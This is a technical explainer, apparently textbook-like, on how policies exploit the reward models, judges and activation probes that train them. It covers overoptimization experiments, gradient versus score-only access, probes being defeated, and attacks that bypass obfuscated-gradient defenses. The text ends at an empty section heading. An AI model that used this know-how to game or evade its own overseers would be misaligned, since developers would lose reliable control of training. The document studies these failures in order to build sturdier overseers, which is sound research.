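# Reward models and judges that resist exploitation by the policy they train

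## Overseers, policies and the training loop between them

Large language models learn most of what they know by predicting text. Developers then shape how the models behave in post-training, much of which consists of one model grading another. The model being trained is the policy. It produces an output, an overseer scores it, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the overseer has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. The overseer takes people's place because training produces far more outputs than they could read.

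Overseers come in several forms. A reward model gives an output a single number. A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. A judge is an ordinary language model that takes grading instructions and one or more outputs and returns a verdict, often after reasoning in writing. The score is always a proxy for a standard that the developers care about but cannot apply to every output. Optimization favors high-scoring outputs, including those the overseer scored too high by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimization when the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. They often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

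### How a reward model learns from comparisons

It is easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark out of ten. The usual training data therefore consist of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard training rule from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The model gives every item a score r and sets the probability that a person picks item i over item j at

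P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. To produce the scores, developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that reads its final internal state and outputs one number, r(x, y). Training then minimizes, for each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the human choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude one minus the predicted probability, so it is more than twice as large for the misranked pair (0.69 against 0.31).

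The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. It also constrains the scores only on answers in the dataset. The score for an answer unlike any of those is an extrapolation that was not checked during training.

### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy π to maximize a regularized objective, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write as

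E_x [ E_(y∼π) [ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

The first term is the average score of the policy's own outputs. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, on the distance between the policy and its starting point π_ref. This distance is measured by KL divergence, the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under π_ref. If training confined a policy to a set of answers that together made up 1% of its original outputs, and left their relative frequencies unchanged, the divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The usual optimizers, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), sample outputs, collect their scores and adjust the policy's weights slightly to make higher-scoring outputs more likely.

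Best-of-n sampling is a cruder method that applies the same kind of pressure without any training. It draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from that policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

### What makes an overseer valid

We call an overseer valid if it ranks the policy's current outputs as the true standard would. The definition uses ranks because wrong scores don't always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that exceeds the true reward by a fixed constant. This proxy is miscalibrated everywhere, but selecting on it can never lower true quality.

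Razin and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy relative to a distribution of output pairs, as the share of pairs that the reward model and the true reward rank the same way. Validity is accuracy on pairs from the current policy, and every policy update changes that distribution. Developers usually measure accuracy on a fixed test set instead, so a good result is much weaker evidence of validity than it seems.

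An overseer can be accurate on random test pairs and still often select bad outputs when it chooses among many samples. Suppose, hypothetically, that one output in a thousand contains a flourish that makes the answer worse but that the overseer scores above everything else. About 0.2% of random test pairs include such an output, so the overseer can still reach 99.8% accuracy. With the same overseer, best-of-1,000 selection will return a flawed output in 63% of cases (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). Training has a similar but more gradual effect, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, defines the mismatch between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the optimized policy's outputs as the reward-model generalization gap.

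A valid overseer may still be close to useless for training, which is a different defect from being exploitable. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

### Adversarial examples and two kinds of access

An adversarial example is an input constructed, or found by search, to make a model err. Researchers have demonstrated such inputs for many kinds of neural networks. For an overseer, the input is an output of the policy, and the damaging error is a score higher than the output deserves. Because training searches for high scores, it also searches for any outputs the overseer scores too highly, even if no one intends an attack.

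How efficient the search is depends on what information the optimizer has access to. With score-only access, it can only submit outputs and read their scores, as in best-of-n sampling and ordinary reinforcement learning. The optimizer must therefore sample an exploit before it can reinforce it.

With white-box access, the optimizer can also use the overseer's weights and gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each number in the overseer's internal representation of the input would affect the score. The optimizer can follow the gradient towards an exploit that sampling might never have found.

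### The gold-reward experiment

Researchers had often seen overoptimization but had not measured it carefully, because tracking true quality throughout a training run takes a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold" reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold reward throughout. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is made larger than the proxies to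 imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture.

The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast optimization raises the gold reward at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the slope is 1 − 0.2d, so the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and the gain is gone by d = 10. A d of 5 means a KL of 25 nats, which best-of-n would reach only with some 200 billion samples, whereas the experiment stopped at 60,000 samples and about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gently, returning to zero at about 2.7 times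 the peak distance instead of twice. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy reward would still raise gold reward by a fixed fraction of a point on average. That fraction is the gold variance divided by the sum of the two variances, or one half when they are equal. Selecting on noise would therefore waste some optimization effort but would not lower gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training data, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality. The proxy loses validity, in the sense used above, as the policy moves toward these outputs.

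Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, but above that number, more comparisons helped. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so d is not a valid measure for comparing methods.

A riddle among the paper's sample questions asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Among a hundred, it was a remark about tornadoes (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55), so the gold model also scored a wrong answer above the right one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures the distance between proxy and gold but not the distance between gold and what people want.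 They also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate an overseer, and warned that the curves might break down for models that could. Both of their optimizers had access only to scores, so the curves don't show what access to gradients would add.

### Later experiments with the same design

The same rise and fall has appeared outside the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. A plain quadratic in d fit about as well, so the result doesn't single out that curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with a judge that checks medical answers against a list of criteria, and had a stronger judge from another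 developer grade the same answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not produce that divergence, though a bias that changes with the policy might.

However, true reward does not always decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites theoretical work on selection among samples in which true reward may also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the favored outputs.

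Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied it from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the peak gold reward grows roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold increase, √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so each further gain in resistance to overoptimization requires a much larger increase in data. They used best-of-n and an idealized reweighting of samples and trained no policies, and log M without the root fitted almost as well.

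Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs, retraining the reward model, and training the policy again. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL passed about 200. Later rounds avoided the collapse, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

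Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used the same design in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* to check how well test accuracy predicts policy quality. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark only partly predicted the resulting policy's quality, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Testing on answers from the model they were about to train did not consistently improve the prediction. This fits the definition of validity, since those answers come from the policy before optimization. For PPO, tests were more predictive when their chosen answers ranked near the top by gold reward, where answers end up after heavy optimization.

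In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. They trained some judges of short stories to reason before giving a verdict and others to answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the policies they trained reached a lower peak. The comparison is not clean, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method, the gold model was of the answer-only kind, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive (42 wins out of 80 for the answer-only side). Stronger evidence comes from a single training run, in which a reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the same judge did later, at 82.3%.

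The same experiments qualify the finding that policy size hardly matters. Under a reasoning judge, the policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and the one with 4 billion around step 320, while the smallest were still near their best when the recording ended. Training steps and KL are different measures, so this does not contradict the 2022 result, but it does suggest that an overseer can stop being useful sooner when the policy is stronger. A high gold rating also did not guarantee good stories. In one of the settings where the answer-only judges did better, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line.

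## How training pressure reaches the overseer: through scores or through gradients

An overseer's mistakes harm a policy only through the updates that training makes to the policy's weights. The two standard ways to compute those updates are policy-gradient methods, which need only the overseer's scores, and reward backpropagation, which also needs the overseer's gradients. Language models nearly always learn by policy gradients, but image generators can learn either way, so most of the evidence on the effect of using the overseer's gradients comes from image generation.

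### Updates from scores alone

Write θ for the policy's weights. The score r(x, y) of a particular output doesn't depend on θ. Only π(y|x), the probability of producing that output, does. The gradient of the average score is therefore the sum, over all outputs, of r(x, y) ∇π(y|x). Because ∇π = π ∇log π, this sum is also an average over the policy's own samples:

∇_θ E_(y∼π)[ r(x, y) ] = E_(y∼π)[ r(x, y) ∇_θ log π(y|x) ].

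Trainers usually replace the score with the advantage A(x, y), which *BAPO* (2025) defines as how much better an action is than the policy's expected result. Subtracting the expected score makes the estimate less noisy. It leaves the average update unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's samples. The update is then

E[ A(x, y) ∇_θ log π(y|x) ].

Suppose the policy samples four answers to a prompt, and the overseer scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5. The update makes the fourth answer more likely and the others less likely. If the fourth answer scored 1.0 because of a flourish that the overseer overrates, the score doesn't identify the flourish as the cause, and every token of the answer gets the same weight of 0.5. Training isolates the flourish only over many samples, because it recurs in high-scoring answers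 and the words around it do not.

*REAL* (2026) describes the reward in this formula as a scalar weight on the gradient, and notes that the derivation assumes the reward does not depend on the policy's weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the only gradient the method needs is that of the policy's log-probability, so it works even when the process that produces the reward cannot be differentiated. The overseer may be a program, a person or a model behind an interface. The first drawback the textbook lists is high variance, so a usable estimate can take many samples.

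Rare exploits are especially hard to find when training pressure comes only through scores, because the policy must produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. If the policy produces a certain exploit once in a million outputs, a run of 100,000 samples has about a 10% chance of containing it. The odds improve when weaker versions of the exploit also score well, because training can reinforce those first and approach the full version step by step.

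### Updates from the overseer's gradient

Now suppose that the output is a list of continuous numbers, such as pixel values, and that the policy computes it as y = g_θ(x, z), where z is random noise drawn beforehand. The score is then a differentiable function of the weights from end to end, and the chain rule gives

∇_θ r(x, y) = (∂y/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_y r(x, y).

The factor ∇_y r is the overseer's gradient with respect to the output, and ∂y/∂θ converts it into changes to the policy's weights. A single output is enough to compute the update.

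Gradients cannot pass from the overseer back to the policy through ordinary sampled text. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. A tiny change in the weights either leaves the drawn token the same or switches it to a different one, so the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the token switches. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, where they trained a model to answer questions from its own written reasoning alone. They could not backpropagate from the answer through the sampled reasoning to the weights that produced it, so they used a policy gradient.

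Relaxed tokens restore the path for gradients from the score to the policy's weights. Instead of one token, the policy passes on a weighted mixture of token vectors, for example 0.7 of "good", 0.2 of "great" and 0.1 of "bad". A small change in the policy's weights might now shift 0.7 to 0.701, and the score changes smoothly in response. The usual method, Gumbel-Softmax, adds random noise to the model's raw output for each token, divides by a temperature and converts the results into weights that sum to one. At a low temperature, the mixture is close to a single token. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models to reason in such mixtures, reports that Gumbel-Softmax keeps the mixtures near the distribution of real tokens and so lowers the risk that they correspond to nothing in the vocabulary.

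That risk matters for an overseer because it learned from real text, and nothing in that training taught it to score mixtures sensibly. An exploit that works on mixtures may also fail when the policy has to pick actual words. The overseer must also share the policy's vocabulary, or the mixture is meaningless as input. These difficulties help explain why relaxed tokens remain unusual in post-training, although researchers have used gradients to search for text that fools reward models.

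The reward model's gradient can reach an image generator directly. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it in each of, say, 50 steps, and every step is differentiable. *ImageReFL* (2025) describes the common recipe, which is to generate an image, pass it with its prompt to the reward model, and use the negated score as the training loss. Backpropagating through all the steps takes a lot of memory, so most implementations backpropagate only through the last ones. *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (2026) traces these methods from ReFL, which scored a one-step prediction of the finished image, to DRaFT, which scored the finished image itself, and then to Adjoint Matching, which computes the gradient with less memory.

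### What a slope costs

Suppose an optimizer needs the slope of the score with respect to each of an output's 1,000 adjustable numbers. With score-only access, it can estimate each slope by moving one number slightly, rescoring the output and dividing the change in score by the size of the move. This takes 1,001 scorings, one for the original output and one for each number. With white-box access, one forward and one backward pass yield all 1,000 slopes, using about as much compute as a few scorings. For an output with a million numbers, score-only access would take 1,000,001 scorings, while white-box access would still take only one backward pass. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) mentions a training method for image generators, FDFO, that uses finite differences of this general kind in place of policy gradients.

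A policy gradient changes all the numbers at once, at random, but this takes no fewer samples than changing them one at a time. Let the policy's output be μ + σε, where ε consists of n independent standard normal numbers, and let the score near μ be linear with slope vector a. With the score at μ subtracted, one sample gives the slope estimate (a·ε)ε. Its average is exactly a, but its expected squared error is (n + 1)|a|², or 1,001|a|² when n = 1,000. Averaging over N samples divides this error by N, so it takes about 1,001 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

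Training can make progress with less accurate estimates than that, because the errors of successive small updates partly cancel. A real policy also varies its outputs in far fewer ways than those outputs have pixels or tokens. The 1,001 is best read as an illustration of how the number of score evaluations grows with the number of independent directions.

### The same error at different speeds

A toy overseer shows what the difference in cost does to reward hacking. Let u be the amount of useful detail in an output, which is best at 1, and v the amount of padding, which is best at 0. The overseer measures quality correctly but adds a bonus for padding:

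true quality: Q = 10 − (1 − u)² − v²

score: r = Q + 4v

At the starting point u = 0, v = 0, the score and true quality both equal 9. The slope of the score there is 2 in the direction of detail (u) and 4 in the direction of padding (v). An optimizer that keeps following the slope moves along the line v = 2u. True quality rises to 9.2 at u = 0.2, falls back to 9 at u = 0.4, and ends at 6 when the score reaches its maximum of 14.

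Backpropagation computes the slope exactly. A policy gradient estimates it from outputs scattered around the current point, whose average score is r − 2σ². Because 2σ² is constant, subtracting it doesn't change the slope, so both methods follow the same line on average, past the same peak to the same bad optimum. If the output has 998 other numbers that don't affect the score, backpropagation gives a gradient of zero for each, but every sampled estimate contains noise in all of them. Someone who stops both runs after scoring the same number of outputs may therefore find the policy-gradient run near the peak and the backpropagation run far beyond it, and wrongly conclude that gradients caused the harm.

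The equivalence fails if the score has errors finer than the policy's random variation. Suppose the overseer also adds 0.01·sin(1000·y_i) for each of 1,000 output numbers y_i. Each ripple adds at most 0.01 points, but its slope can reach 10, which is steeper than anything in the toy score at the start. An optimizer that follows the exact gradient can climb all the ripples together and gain 10 points by moving each number less than 0.002, a change no one would notice. Adversarial examples against image classifiers also work by adding up many tiny contributions. If the policy instead samples with noise of σ = 0.01, averaging over the noise multiplies each ripple by e^(−50), and a policy gradient contains practically no trace of it.

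*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) states that, for image generators, backpropagation and policy optimization over the same noisy sampling process estimate the same gradient in expectation but with different variance. It adds that backpropagation follows the overseer's gradient exactly in every sample, including directions that raise the score without improving the image, while policy optimization follows it only on average, smoothed by the policy's noise. This noise protects against exploitation of the overseer, so backpropagation through an equally noisy process gains the same protection once the optimizer averages over enough samples. The protection fades if training makes the policy nearly deterministic, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists as a common failure of policy optimization.

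### What happened to image generators

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which trains an image generator on the gradient of the overseer's score, and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. One overseer was a model that rates the aesthetic quality of images from 1 to 10, used with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient method that needed 50,000 scorings to reach 7.4. The gradient tended to explode when passed back through all 50 denoising steps, and passing it through only the final step gave the most improvement for the computation used.

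The images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Clark and colleagues took this as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disputes this, proving that collapse follows from maximizing expected reward without restriction. The best such policy always produces its top-scoring output, even if the overseer is right to rank that output first. Lost variety is therefore weak evidence that an overseer has made mistakes. The argument also explains why Clark and colleagues failed to prevent collapse by randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor. The partly disabled predictor is effectively another reward with its own maximum.

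Their experiment with an image classifier is better evidence. In one case, they prompted the generator for a mouse and rewarded it when the classifier labeled the picture a cat. The trained generator kept the mouse's shape almost unchanged but gave it cat-like texture, which was enough for the classifier to label it a cat. Training had exposed a real error in the classifier, though the experiment was designed to find one.

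*VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) shows a more complete breakdown. After 500 training steps, a generator trained by reward backpropagation without a KL term no longer depicted the animals in its prompts and produced texture-like noise. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The baseline runs in *VARD* also updated all the weights, while DRaFT originally trained only a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter), so the *VARD* version had more freedom to drift.

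VARD also uses gradients. It trains a value function, a network that predicts a finished image's score from a partly denoised version, and then backpropagates through that network with a penalty for moving away from the original model. VARD reached high rewards, and its images stayed closer to the original model's than images from methods without the penalty. So using gradients is not enough to cause a breakdown.

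The value function learns from scores alone, so this method also works when the overseer has no usable gradient. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a similar system, LaSRO, which learns a differentiable substitute for the reward. In both cases, the policy can exploit errors in the learned function as well as errors in the original overseer.

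Dai and colleagues also report average scores from HPSv2, a reward model trained on human preferences, on prompts outside the training set. The average rose from 0.270 before training to 0.347 with DRaFT using a one-step gradient and 0.359 with VARD, but fell to 0.247 with DDPO. We learn little about how well an overseer withstands optimization from a policy whose proxy reward never rose, so comparing damage after a fixed amount of training is misleading.

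### Comparisons at equal reward

A fair test would compare two policies with the same proxy reward, one trained by each method, and measure which has lost more quality. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates why matching rewards is useful, since its runs with and without a KL penalty showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the two methods. It plots how well images matched their prompts, and how varied they were, against the aesthetic score that training maximized. ReFL and DRaFT, which train through gradients, reached high scores while both other measures fell sharply. With DDPO, which trains through scores alone, image variety also collapsed quickly, but DDPO never reached comparable aesthetic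 scores, so the curves can't be compared at the high scores where the gradient methods did the most damage.

In a second experiment, the same researchers gave every method an equal budget of queries to the aesthetic predictor. PPO trained directly on the predictor's scores. SEIKO and the researchers' own method, SQDF, trained a proxy on those scores and used the proxy's gradient. All the methods penalized KL divergence. ImageReward, a separate reward model, measured how well each image matched its prompt.

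| Method | Update uses | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Scores | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap variant | Proxy's gradient | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 |
| SEIKO, UCB variant | Proxy's gradient | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.40 |
| SQDF, bootstrap variant | Proxy's gradient | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 |
| SQDF, UCB variant | Proxy's gradient | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.51 |

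PPO gained the least aesthetic score, and its images matched their prompts about as badly as SEIKO's. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 1.30 for PPO's ImageReward, the order of those three rows means little. The gap between SEIKO and SQDF is much larger than the spread, and both use gradients, so how an optimizer applies a gradient evidently matters a great deal. SQDF differs in several ways: it backpropagates through a one-step prediction of the image, gives less weight to early denoising steps and reuses old samples.

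Tighkhorshid and colleagues compared the methods on distillation, in which a generator with few denoising steps learns to match one with many. They kept the overseer, starting weights and training budget the same. The overseer compared the two generators' images using frozen image encoders. The researchers measured the results with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. Policy gradients gave the lower FID in all four comparisons. On small ImageNet pictures, the FID was 18.8 against 21.7 with one encoder and 18.6 against 19.8 with four. With Stable Diffusion, the corresponding results were 27.4 against 31.8 and 26.4 against 29.6.

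These results fit the idea that sampling noise protects against fine-grained errors, but they don't isolate the effect of that noise. The backpropagation runs used a noise-free sampling process and cut the gradient short to save memory, and the researchers did not match the final rewards. The ImageNet gap with four encoders is also smaller than the standard deviation of the policy-gradient runs.

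Policy gradients did not prevent overoptimization either. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues extended a Stable Diffusion run from the planned 20 epochs to 50, structured artifacts had appeared by epoch 35, and the overseer did not penalize them. The researchers trace this to directions in image space along which the encoders' output does not change to first order. The score has no slope in those directions, so neither method gets a signal to oppose drift along them.

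They also rewarded images for compressing to a small file. File size changes in jumps, so the gradient of this reward is zero wherever it exists, and backpropagation can't use it to train the model. The policy gradient still moved the images toward large, dark areas of nearly constant color. Clark and colleagues had earlier made backpropagation possible for a similar reward by using a differentiable version of the compression algorithm.

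Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, describe the same kind of hacking under policy gradients, with higher contrast and sharper but distorted features. They blame part of it on "reward backpropagation", their term for assigning the final score to every denoising step. This uses no gradient from the overseer, so their finding is not evidence about white-box access. None of these experiments matches proxy reward, sampling noise and KL penalty at once, so how much extra harm gradients do at equal reward is still unmeasured.

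### Overseers that read the policy's activations

An overseer can also read the policy's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes an output. This is useful because activations may contain information that the text doesn't show. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to detect some property from the activations. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes as the reward for training a model to make factually correct claims.

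If the probe reads the policy itself, its score depends on the policy's weights even for a fixed output. Write it as s_θ(x, y) = w·h_θ(x, y) + b, where h_θ stands for the activations. The gradient of the average score then has two terms:

∇_θ E[ s_θ ] = E[ s_θ ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) + ∇_θ s_θ(x, y) ].

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which changes what the policy writes. The second term gives training pressure a third path by changing the activations behind a given text, so the score can rise while the policy writes exactly the same words.

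Viteri and colleagues derive this two-term formula for a reward computed with the policy's own weights. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer after reading its own reasoning, compared with a frozen baseline. They deliberately keep both terms because they want the model to get better at using the reasoning. To check whether the reasoning itself had also improved, they gave it to models that had taken no part in the training, including Mistral, Phi and the much weaker GPT-2. The reasoning was still informative to these models, which changes to the original model's weights could not explain.

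For an overseer, the second term is a defect. Trainers can delete it by treating the score as a constant when they compute the update, which removes the direct pressure on the activations. But the weights still change, and the activations change with them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) measured this drift in models trained with a verifiable reward. It used a probe that detected whether the answer to a problem was derivable, with a positive score meaning "derivable". In the easier setting, the probe was 99% accurate on the base model. When the same probe was applied unchanged to ten trained models that the paper classes as collapsed, problems without a derivable answer averaged between +2 and +13, so the probe typically misclassified them as derivable. Derivable problems averaged higher, at +22 to +27, so the probe still largely ranked the problems correctly even though its original cutoff no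 longer worked.

This kind of drift occurs even when the policy is not rewarded for fooling the probe. Other experiments have shown that policies trained against a monitor that reads their activations can learn to defeat it.

Applying the probe to a frozen copy of the model closes this path. The trainer saves the weights θ₀ before training, lets the policy write an output, then runs the output through the saved copy and applies the probe there to get s(x, y) = w·h_θ₀(x, y) + b. No update to θ can change h_θ₀ for a given text, so ∇_θ s(x, y) = 0, which is the condition *REAL* states for the policy gradient. The policy can now raise its score only by writing something different. Each output requires one extra pass through the saved copy. If training changes only a low-rank adapter, the trainer doesn't have to store a second model, because switching the adapter off recovers the original weights.

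The frozen copy loses part of the benefit of using activations, because it processes the policy's text as the old model would. It can't detect anything that exists only in the new policy's activations, such as knowledge acquired during training. It is in effect a reward model for text, built from an earlier version of the policy. The policy can still find text that it scores too highly, and an optimizer with white-box access can still follow its gradient with respect to that text.

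## When a blocked gradient looks like robustness

An optimizer that follows an overseer's gradient can reach exploits that sampling would rarely find, so one possible defense is to remove the gradient. Designers of image classifiers did this in the 2010s, sometimes unintentionally. Their classifiers withstood the standard gradient-based attacks, but the adversarial examples still existed and better attacks found them. Researchers call a gradient obfuscated when it is missing, noisy or otherwise useless to these standard attacks.

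Many overseers have obfuscated gradients because of how they produce a score. Examples include judges that answer yes or no and judges that write out their reasoning before giving a mark. This protects them only if the optimizer needs the gradient.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference whose designers had claimed, but not mathematically proved, robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the designers' limits on image changes.

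A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because one step of the computation is not differentiable. For instance, thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. A classifier with this encoding kept 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack.

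Athalye and colleagues got past the encoding with a substitute gradient. Their attack runs the real classifier forward, but on the backward pass it replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth function that resembles it. If a preprocessing step g returns roughly what it receives, the simplest substitute treats the derivative of g as 1:

∇_x f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Each step of the search is slightly off, but many steps together lead to an adversarial example. Accuracy with the encoding alone fell to 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack cut that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

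A stochastic gradient comes from randomness inside the defense. One defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many draws as computationally impossible. But the slope of an average is the average of the slopes:

∇_x E_t[ f(t(x)) ] = E_t[ ∇_x f(t(x)) ],

where t is the random transformation. Averaging sampled gradients at each step cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Against a defense that randomly switched off units in the network, ten samples per step were enough. (Randomness can also serve as the basis of a proof, as in randomized smoothing, which is a different use of it.)

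Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps. Fifty steps with a slope of 0.5 each give a product of about 10^−15, and fifty with a slope of 2 give about 10^15. PixelDefend ran each image through a long clean-up procedure before classifying it, and the PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues treated the clean-up as returning its input unchanged on the backward pass, and accuracy dropped to 9%.

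### What the warning signs can and can't establish

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defense is hiding its gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on how far it may change the input still sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
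- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

All five indicate that the gradient search is broken. For example, a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient, so an attack without gradients should never outperform a white-box attack.

Any of the five signs on the list suggests a blocked gradient, but the absence of all five doesn't rule one out. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might miss cases, but later researchers still took passing it as evidence that their defenses' robustness was real. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They tested a defense that adds learned amounts of random noise inside a network and that had passed the checklist in its original paper. They used adversarial training on image classifiers with and without the noise.

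Under a ten-step gradient attack, the network's accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged 25 noisy gradients per step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below the plain network's. The same reversal occurred for every noise variant and both network designs in the study. Popovic and colleagues add that averaging won't expose every obfuscated gradient.

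The third sign must be adapted for overseers of text. Attacks on image classifiers are usually limited to small changes to a given picture, but a policy can replace its whole answer. Reinforcement learning is therefore closer to an unlimited attack, which is much harder for an overseer to withstand than small edits to a fixed answer.

### Overseers whose gradients are already blocked

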